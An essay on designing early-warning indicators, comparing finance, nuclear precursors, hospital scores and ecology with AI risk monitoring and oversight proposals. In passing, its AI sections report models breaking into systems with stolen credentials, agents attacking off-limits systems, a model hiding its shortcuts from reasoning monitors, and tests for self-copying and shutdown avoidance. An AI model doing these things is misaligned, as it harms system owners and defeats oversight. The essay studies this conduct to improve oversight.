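In a currency crisis, a country's currency suddenly loses much of its value, or the central bank rapidly uses up foreign reserves defending it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching monthly figures such as exports and the exchange rate. A figure that crosses a set threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

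Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history, because a normal month in one country would be alarming in another. In an example from *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), the worst tenth of readings count as signals. The yearly loss of foreign reserves needed for a signal is then about 9% in Thailand, 22% in Korea and almost 50% in Mexico.

To set the percentile, economists look for the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

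noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate

This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The invented indicator above scores 0.125, and an indicator that signals equally often in calm times and before crises scores 1. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) applied the method to 23 countries. An overvalued exchange rate scored 0.25, so its signals were four times as common before crises as in calm times. Falling stock prices scored 1.59, so their signals were more common in calm times than before crises.

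An indicator can have a low ratio and still miss most crises. One that catches only 10% of crises and has a false-alarm rate of 1% scores 0.1, better than the invented indicator. Edison found that the exchange rate had the best ratio of all the indicators but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signaled at least once.

All these scores come from the same crises that economists used to set the thresholds. Berg and Pattillo therefore tested how well the method would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis from earlier data alone. They combined the indicators into a probability of crisis for each country and month, and counted any probability above 25% as an alarm.

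| May 1995 to December 1997 | Months with a crisis in the next two years | Calm months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The hit rate was 25% and the false-alarm rate 15%. About 63% of the alarms were false. Raising the cutoff to 50% left only six alarms, five of them correct, but missed 96% of the months before a crisis. The alarms did point in the right direction, since a crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of those without. But the difference is small, and the months came from far fewer separate crises. If crises had been as rare as in the invented example, an alarm would have raised the chance of a crisis only from 1% to about 1.6%.

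The two other models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts. IMF staff then tracked several models in real time, so no one could adjust a model to fit the outcome. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. Two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

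The global crisis of 2008 was a harder test. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) compared 107 countries using more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Rose and Spiegel already knew a crisis had happened and tried only to explain why some countries suffered more than others. Only one cause, a large earlier rise in stock prices, reliably predicted a worse crisis. House prices and the quality of bank regulation did not. Their 2010 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, again found few clear and reliable indicators.

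Rose and Spiegel did not model how trouble spreads between countries, which they acknowledge could explain their result. A country with sound banks can still suffer if its trading partners collapse. Their result therefore casts more doubt on predicting which countries will suffer most than on predicting that a crisis is coming.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, favors the credit gap, an indicator designed for banking crises. It compares the debts of a country's households and companies with their long-run trend, both as a percentage of the economy's yearly output. If debts are 150% of output and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 points. International banking rules suggest that banks build up extra capital once the gap passes 2 points, and hold the maximum extra amount once it reaches 10. BIS economists found that, of the single indicators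 they tested, the credit gap gave the fewest false alarms when thresholds had to catch at least two-thirds of crises.

The credit gap also gives false alarms. China's gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, but no general banking crisis followed in the next three years. The alarm may have been wrong, or the Chinese government may have prevented a crisis by restricting lending during that time. Berg and Pattillo point out that a good warning system can stop working once people know about it, because governments act on its signals.

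Another problem is that economists estimate the trend from past data, and new data can change their estimate of where it stood. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the Federal Reserve found that, for the US, later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself. Someone looking back may therefore see a clear warning that wasn't there at the time. Models that use only data from before 2007 would have predicted the crisis in many countries, with rapid credit growth as one of the main signs. But economists usually choose the variables for such tests knowing which crisis they are trying to explain.

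### Near misses at nuclear plants

Severe damage to a reactor's core is too rare for regulators to calculate a hit rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead studies accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. It set up its program in 1979, shortly after a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as virtually absolute, because inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. Analysts screen the reports and enter the serious events into a computer model of the plant. The model calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

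Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the crew then has a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. With both generators available and failing independently, the probability would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000. The storm during the repair is therefore 50 times as serious, though the two events might look the same from outside because the plant keeps power in both cases.

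Inspectors sometimes find a fault before any accident has begun, such as a generator that would not have started at any time in the past three months. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, most events count as precursors if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000,000, as "important" if it is at least 1 in 10,000 and as "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

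NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists the significant accident precursors. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 40%. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and they put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core was damaged. Analysts rated the Davis-Besse event only after the Three Mile Island accident, but the case shows that a near miss can reveal the cause of a later accident.

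Dividing the sum of the probabilities by the total years of reactor operation gives a rough yearly risk per reactor. Sattison reports estimates of 2.3 in 1,000 for 1969 to 1979 and 0.16 in 1,000 for 1980 and 1981, a fourteenfold fall. The number of precursors per year had not fallen, but they had become much less severe, so counting them alone would have missed the improvement. However, according to NRC, three severe events contributed to the earlier figure, including Three Mile Island. Two years without another such event could have been partly luck.

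The longer record also shows a decline. The NRC's list has twelve significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s, one in the 2000s and none in the 2010s. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the program's reports, because the rules for selecting events and the models for rating them kept changing. In 1990, for example, analysts rated 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or lacked information. Still, better modeling alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from twelve to one.

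Recent changes are harder to interpret. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, with no statistically significant trend within the decade. NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that safety management is working. But with about seven precursors a year, the test would probably miss even a 50% rise over the decade. The total risk also depends heavily on chance, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of it.

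This program is the closest precedent for tracking a catastrophe that has never happened. Engineers don't have thousands of meltdowns to study, so they use the results of thousands of generator tests to estimate the probability of one step on the way to a meltdown. The method works only if the model includes the right steps. Sattison therefore recommends treating a noteworthy event that doesn't fit the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate.

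### A score at the bedside

Hospitals have far more events to learn from. Nurses across Britain use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians published it in 2017. Nurses score six measurements from 0 to 3, with more points for readings further from normal, and add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. An invented patient might score as follows:

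| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 94% | 1 |
| Receiving oxygen? | No | 0 |
| Upper blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a doctor or an experienced nurse, and 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. This patient reaches the emergency trigger although no single reading is extreme. A score of 3 on any one measurement also calls for an urgent review, so that a dangerous reading isn't missed because the others are normal.

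Like the AI warning levels, the points are ordinal, and adding them up assumes that a point for a fast pulse is as bad as a point for a fever. But doctors can check the totals against what happened to the patients. Gary Smith and colleagues did this in 2013 for the very similar first version, using almost 200,000 sets of readings from about 35,000 hospital admissions. They compared pairs of sets, one taken within 24 hours before a death and one not. The set before the death had the higher score in about 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 86% for unplanned admission to intensive care but only 72% for cardiac arrest.

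Even so, most alarms are false, because few patients are about to die. Suppose 1% of readings come from patients who will die within a day, and a score of 7 or more flags half of these readings and 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 readings, it would flag 50 of the 100 from dying patients and 297 others, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. Some flagged patients may have survived because a doctor came, but a study that looks only at deaths would count their alarms as false too.

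A doctor can check a false alarm in a short visit, so hospitals can tolerate many of them, though staff may ignore alarms that come too often. Even an accurate score helps only if the response works. In a trial in 23 Australian hospitals, published in 2005, some introduced emergency teams that staff could call when a patient's readings became abnormal. Calls rose sharply, but the trial found no significant reduction in cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths taken together.

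### Slow recovery before a collapse

Ecologists have looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a record of earlier collapses. Some lakes, forests and fish stocks can absorb damage for years and then change suddenly. In theory, such a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down.

A simple model shows what to measure. Suppose the amount of algae in a lake is some distance from its normal level, and each day a fraction *a* of that distance remains, plus a random disturbance from the weather:

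distance tomorrow = *a* × distance today + disturbance

If *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after a day. If *a* is 0.9, nine-tenths remain. Slower recovery makes each day's reading more like the day before, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. In this model the autocorrelation from one day to the next is simply *a*. Disturbances also pile up before the lake has recovered from earlier ones, so the readings spread more widely. Their variance, a measure of this spread, is

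variance = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − *a*²)

As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. At 0.99 it is almost 38 times as large as at 0.5. An ecologist can therefore use rising autocorrelation and variance to track the direction of change without knowing how close the tipping point is. Variance alone can mislead, because stormier weather would raise it even if the lake recovered as quickly as before.

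Stephen Carpenter and colleagues confirmed the idea in a whole lake. Starting in 2008, they gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake dominated by smaller fish, and left a similar lake nearby alone. The bass ate the smaller fish and transformed the food web. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake's algae more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers fertilized a lake until the warning signs appeared, then stopped, and the algae bloom subsided.

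Evidence from historical records is weaker. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. But they chose these records because an abrupt change had happened, so the result provides little evidence about how often autocorrelation rises when no abrupt change follows.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that this kind of selection can also create false warning signs. They simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and examined only the few that collapsed by chance. Such a collapse usually takes a long run of bad luck, which looks like slow recovery, so the warning signs appeared in many of the selected records. A fair test needs records chosen without regard to how they ended, or an untouched comparison like the second lake.

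Critical slowing down also doesn't precede every collapse. A large enough shock, such as a chemical spill, can push a healthy lake past its tipping point with no slow recovery beforehand.

### Where AI fits

| Field | Past events | Causal model | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Dozens of crises (Edison counts 94 currency crises in 28 countries from 1970 to 1999) | Partial, and causes change | High if banks lend less or investors panic |
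| Nuclear power | Very few accidents, many near misses | Strong for known faults | Moderate: inspections and repairs |
| Medicine | Many thousands of deaths and emergencies | Good enough to choose what to measure | Low: a short visit |
| Ecology | Few collapses with detailed records | Clear in theory, uncertain in nature | Varies: a fishing ban can be costly |
| AI catastrophe | None | Weak | From an extra test to a halted project |

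Measuring an indicator's accuracy depends most on the number of past events. Nobody can calculate a hit rate for an indicator of AI catastrophe, so a claim that it would catch 80% of catastrophes would be a guess. For smaller harms, such as AI models breaking into outside systems during tests, developers may soon have enough cases to check which indicators changed beforehand. They would also need to include tests in which nothing went wrong, to avoid repeating the mistake made with the climate records.

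The main obstacle to copying the nuclear program is building the causal model. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose failure rates they can measure, whereas developers train an AI model and have only a limited understanding of how it works inside. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Like the failure rate of one generator, the score means little until someone knows what else must fail for an accident to happen.

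To rate the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database, analysts would have to estimate the chances that the model would go further, that nobody would notice, and that it could then do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's simulation of the incident gives a rough figure of 80% for something like the first step. No comparable figures exist for the other steps, so a conditional probability of catastrophe such as 1 in 1,000 would be mostly guesswork. Analysts could still record which safeguards failed and which held, and track whether later incidents get past more of them. Few laws require AI developers to report such near misses, so outsiders would miss many of them.

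AI researchers can test warning indicators by experiment, whereas nuclear engineers can't melt down a reactor to see which readings change first. Like the ecologists who altered one lake and left another alone, AI researchers can train one copy of a model in a way they expect to make it less safe, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two in a sealed test environment. If an indicator changes only in the altered copy, and does so before the bad behavior appears, that is evidence that it works for that model. It may still fail for a much more capable model, just as an indicator from one lake may fail in another.

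The consequences of a false alarm vary more for AI than in the other fields. Repeating a safety test is a small step, like sending a doctor to a bedside, and may be worthwhile even if only one alarm in a hundred is right. Halting a large training run for months is far more disruptive, more like telling a country's banks to stop lending. An indicator too unreliable to justify the halt could still be a good reason to repeat the test.

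## How should indicators be chosen and tied to decisions?

People who build AI risk indicators have to find signs that distinguish danger from safety and decide how people should respond to each one. They should do both before any sign appears.

### Testing a sign before watching for it

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for intelligence analysts, describes a technique called "indicators or signposts of change". Analysts write down competing scenarios and list the actions, statements and events they would expect to see under each. They check the lists regularly and favor the scenario whose signs are appearing. According to the guide *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, this can make disagreements less personal, because people compare events with a shared list instead of attacking each other's judgment.

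When each scenario has a separate list, the same sign can belong on more than one. In 1973, Egypt's troop movements were consistent with both an exercise and an attack. Former CIA officers Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson later described a validation step in their book on structured analysis. Analysts rate how likely each sign is under every scenario, not just the one they listed it for, and discard signs that are about equally likely under all of them. This extends the likelihood ratio to more than two hypotheses.

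Suppose analysts consider three scenarios for 2027, in which developers' control over AI agents weakens, stays the same or improves. People use agents far more in all three. The analysts might rate four signs as follows, with invented figures:

| Sign during 2027 | If control weakens | If control stays the same | If control improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a well-known company | 95% | 95% | 90% |
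| The head of an AI company warns of losing control | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Agents misbehave in a larger share of runs of a repeated test | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Monitors miss a larger share of misbehavior that testers stage | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The break-in would get the most news coverage, but it is almost useless for telling the scenarios apart. With so many agents at work, at least one serious break-in is likely even if control improves. Someone who started with equal chances for the three scenarios would raise the chance of weakening control only from 33% to 34% after a break-in. A worse result on the repeated test might get little attention, but it would raise the chance from 33% to 75%. If the result didn't get worse, the chance would fall to 18%.

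The ratings are still guesses, so several people should make them separately and then compare them. They also need to look for missing scenarios. For example, results on the repeated test would get worse if the testers had made it harder, and none of the three scenarios covers that.

### Signs that would change someone's mind

A sign that distinguishes the scenarios perfectly is still of little use if it will almost certainly never appear. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measures the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. It reports this as a share of what the person would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe will happen. A formula that fits the institute's published examples is

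share of uncertainty resolved = 1 − [*s* × H(*p* if the sign appears) + (1 − *s*) × H(*p* if it doesn't)] ÷ H(*p* now)

Here *s* is the chance that the sign appears and *p* is the person's probability of the catastrophe. H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is zero when the person is certain and highest when *p* is 50%.

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A sign that would raise it to 90%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, resolves about 0.5% of the uncertainty on average. A sign that would raise it only to 20%, but has a 30% chance of appearing, resolves about 7%. Part of the second sign's value comes from its absence, which would lower the estimate to 5.7%.

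*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to look for better questions about AI. Twenty-one experts and three superforecasters were interviewed for about an hour each. They first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The study offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer.

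Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later questions, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

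| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take basic freedoms from many people in a country by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Will an effort to align superintelligent AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
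| Will there be restrictions on computing power? | Platforms | 0.13% |

The rules were specific. For example, one of several ways for the question about freedoms to get a "yes" was for AI systems to freeze assets for over a year, affecting at least 1% of a country's population.

The interviews produced more informative questions for these eight people, but the popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had chosen them for this purpose. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each forecast and were relatively skeptical about AI risk. Their scores show what they expect would change their minds, which may differ from what would or should, and the first real check will come in 2030.

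The study also found that questions about how fast AI is advancing made up 48% of the platforms' set and 36% of the interview set, while questions about concrete harms made up 7% and 20%. Someone who took indicators from the most popular forecasting questions would therefore track AI progress much more than concrete harms.

### How little the next few years may settle

Better questions might still not lead people to agree. The institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that could be settled by 2030 and would change their views on the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned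 participant 31. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas, and the project collected quick forecasts on 33 questions and more careful ones on four.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. If evaluators found such an ability, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%.

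Six questions would resolve no uncertainty for either the median concerned participant or the median skeptic. They included whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI risk would become more politicized, and whether the government would require tests of AI models before release. Other questions mattered to only one group. Knowing whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds, for example, would resolve 2.43% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty but none of the median skeptic's.

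The project didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so a set of indicators might narrow the gap between the two groups more than any single one. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose indicators in the hope that they will settle the probability of catastrophe. An indicator can be useful if it leads people to the same next step even though they still disagree about that probability. The question about METR's findings is a good candidate because it was among the more informative for both groups.

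### A specification for one indicator

One indicator related to that question is the share of hacking tests in which an AI agent attacks a system that its instructions declare off limits. The specification below is for this indicator, and all its figures are invented.

| Entry | Example | Is it a judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Runs in which the agent attacks a forbidden system | Yes. Someone must decide what counts as an attack |
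| Denominator | All completed runs, 1,000 per model | No, once the runs are complete |
| Fixed method | The same 50 sealed scenarios, tools and instructions every three months, for each developer's most capable public model and one old model | Partly. Experts choose the scenarios |
| Expected path | 10% now, 8% in six months, 6% in a year | Yes. Forecasters write it down in advance |
| Rule for moving up | "Rising" if two tests in a row are at least 3 points above the result a year earlier | Partly. Statistics set a minimum |
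| Rule for moving down | "Falling" if two tests in a row are at least 3 points below it, and models don't recognize the tests more often | Partly, for the same reason |
| Trigger | At 15%, the developer cuts off its agents' internet access within 14 days, until a new test gives a result below 10% | Yes |
| Responsible body | A government institute runs the test, and a named executive cuts off access | Yes, and a political one |

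The 3-point rule limits the effect of luck. If the true rate stays at 10% and the runs are independent, two tests of 1,000 runs each will differ by 3 points or more only about one time in 40. The old model is a check on the method because its weights don't change. If its result suddenly rises, the testers should suspect their equipment or grading before they blame the new models.

A fall from 10% to 8% in six months would be good news for users, but the forecasters would have expected it. If the result stayed at 10%, the risk would be unchanged, but the forecasters should become more worried because the fall they expected didn't happen.

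This indicator measures behavior per test run, so it can fall while total harm grows. The institute would also need to know how many tasks agents carry out in ordinary use and how often those tasks go wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, CNAS (2026), a US think tank, warned that policymakers and the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg" and called for the government to receive more information.

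Almost every row of the table involves judgment. Writing these judgments down lets a critic object specifically to the 15% trigger and keeps a company from quietly changing it to 20% after a bad result, though it doesn't make the judgments correct.

### What a direction can settle

Suppose an AI accident would cost $100 billion. Repeating a safety test would cost $1 million and cut the chance of the accident by a tenth. Halting the project for three months would cost $5 billion and halve the chance. On expected cost alone, the test is worth repeating if the chance of the accident is above 0.01%, and the halt is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%.

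Then an indicator convinces everyone that the chance has doubled. A skeptic goes from 0.1% to 0.2% and a worried colleague from 6% to 12%. Both estimates are far above 0.01%, so the two people can agree to repeat the test at once without discussing whose number is right. They can't agree on the halt, because the doubling changes only the worried colleague's mind, and it does so only because that colleague had already estimated the level of risk.

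A rise in a well-chosen indicator is often reason enough to look closer, report more often or prepare a safeguard, because these steps usually take few resources and can be reversed. But deciding how much to spend or whether to stop requires at least a rough estimate of the risk's level. A government that knows only that a risk has doubled might double its budget for preventing it, but it can't tell whether the old budget was sensible.

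A trigger should allow for how long the response takes to prepare, as well as what it costs. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that defenders against AI-assisted hacking may need only a few weeks' notice, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take much longer to prepare. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the response takes a year, the ability will double three times while people prepare, so the trigger should be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the response takes three weeks, the trigger could be at almost 90% of that level.

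Some steps can't be undone. Lawfare gives the examples of releasing an open model and exporting computer chips. A rising indicator can be a good reason to delay such a step for a few weeks while someone investigates, since the company can still release the model later. A permanent ban would require a judgment about how large the risk is.

### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment connects an indicator to a response before anyone knows whether the condition will be met. AI developers' capability thresholds are supposed to work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the full form, in which a company whose model reaches a threshold must pause development or deployment if it can't bring its safeguards up to the matching standard.

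Such promises are attractive because people who disagree about the risk can accept them. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. If they agreed on a $1 billion response to that finding, the skeptic's expected cost would be $10 million, and the concerned participant would get the response in the situation they fear.

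Once the condition is met, the skeptic owes the full $1 billion and so has a strong reason to argue that the test was flawed. A company can also change its mind before the condition is met, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it retreated from its original promise to pause. Its argument about less careful competitors was serious, but the company could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise.

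Most of the twelve company safety frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. Some flexibility is reasonable while the science is immature, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to do what is appropriate. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which may encourage vague wording because vague promises are harder to break.

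One solution is to make public authorities responsible for the decision and give them the power to enforce it. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, propose enforceable checkpoints when a model's capabilities "materially exceed demonstrated safeguards". The developer would have to present a credible argument that it is safe to continue, and the authorities could impose limits or a temporary suspension. However, hacking ability and the strength of safeguards have no common unit, so the authorities would have to judge when one exceeds the other. They would need something close to a level of risk, not just its direction.

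### When people aim at the measure

Attaching consequences to an indicator gives people a reason to change the number without changing the danger. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

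This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a government fines companies for every AI incident they report. Incidents rise from 100 to 120, but managers become less willing to classify doubtful cases as incidents, and the share reported falls from 80% to 50%. The government sees reports fall from 80 to 60 and concludes that the fines are working. AI training can have a similar effect. In the Google run, pressure on a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less, but there was no evidence that it took fewer.

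The government could instead fine companies for hiding incidents, which would make honest reporting the cheaper choice. It could also keep a second measure with no consequences, such as an anonymous survey of engineers. If reports fell while the survey showed more incidents, officials would know to investigate.

The usual way to protect test scores is to keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train a model on them. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary US framework in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as "frontier". But outsiders can't check a secret test, so they would not know if the agency made it easier.

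Tests also become less secret with use, because each run gives developers another chance to learn what is in them. Testers eventually need new questions, but the indicator depends on a fixed method, so they can run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to compare the results. If the models misbehave in 10% of runs on the old test and 14% on the new one, a later result of 14% on the new test is roughly equivalent to 10% on the old one and doesn't show an increase in misbehavior. The conversion is only approximate, since the gap between the two tests might be much different for a future model.

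### A weekly council

Even a well-designed indicator needs someone to review it. In August 2026, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, called for an "AI risks council" in an article the Oman Observer published as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior US intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what they should do if it were true.

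Each meeting would produce a classified assessment covering the plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that none of this requires a new agency or law, and points to a body she set up at CISA in which rival companies shared information about cyberattacks.

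The proposal's best feature is the named official. The Cold War's Watch Committee also met every week, but a warning could still fail because nobody acted on it. The powers Easterly suggests mostly suit indicators that track the direction of risk rather than its level. More testing, for example, is worthwhile even on weak evidence, because a false alarm would do little harm.

The case for the council is weaker than it appears, though. Easterly cites the warnings before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima accident. Disaster followed in all four cases, so we can't learn from them how often similar warnings aren't followed by disaster. Starting from the most dangerous explanation also risks repeating the KGB's mistake of looking mainly for signs that fit its fear. The council could guard against this by asking at each meeting which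 harmless explanation fits the same signs, and what should happen next if that explanation is true. It would also need rules for lowering an alarm, which the article doesn't offer, and a way to handle company leaders who are judging their own products.

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a different kind of body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), it will coordinate both federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and the government's contacts with AI companies and other groups. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it has the access that Easterly wanted, but the announcement didn't mention a regular assessment of warning signs.

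Six weeks later, two senators were still asking the task force to convene AI developers, security companies and government agencies, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). The senators wanted faster work on defenses against AI-assisted hacking and on security standards for AI agents. A rising risk can justify these preparations, and the task force could begin them before anyone agrees on how likely a catastrophe is.
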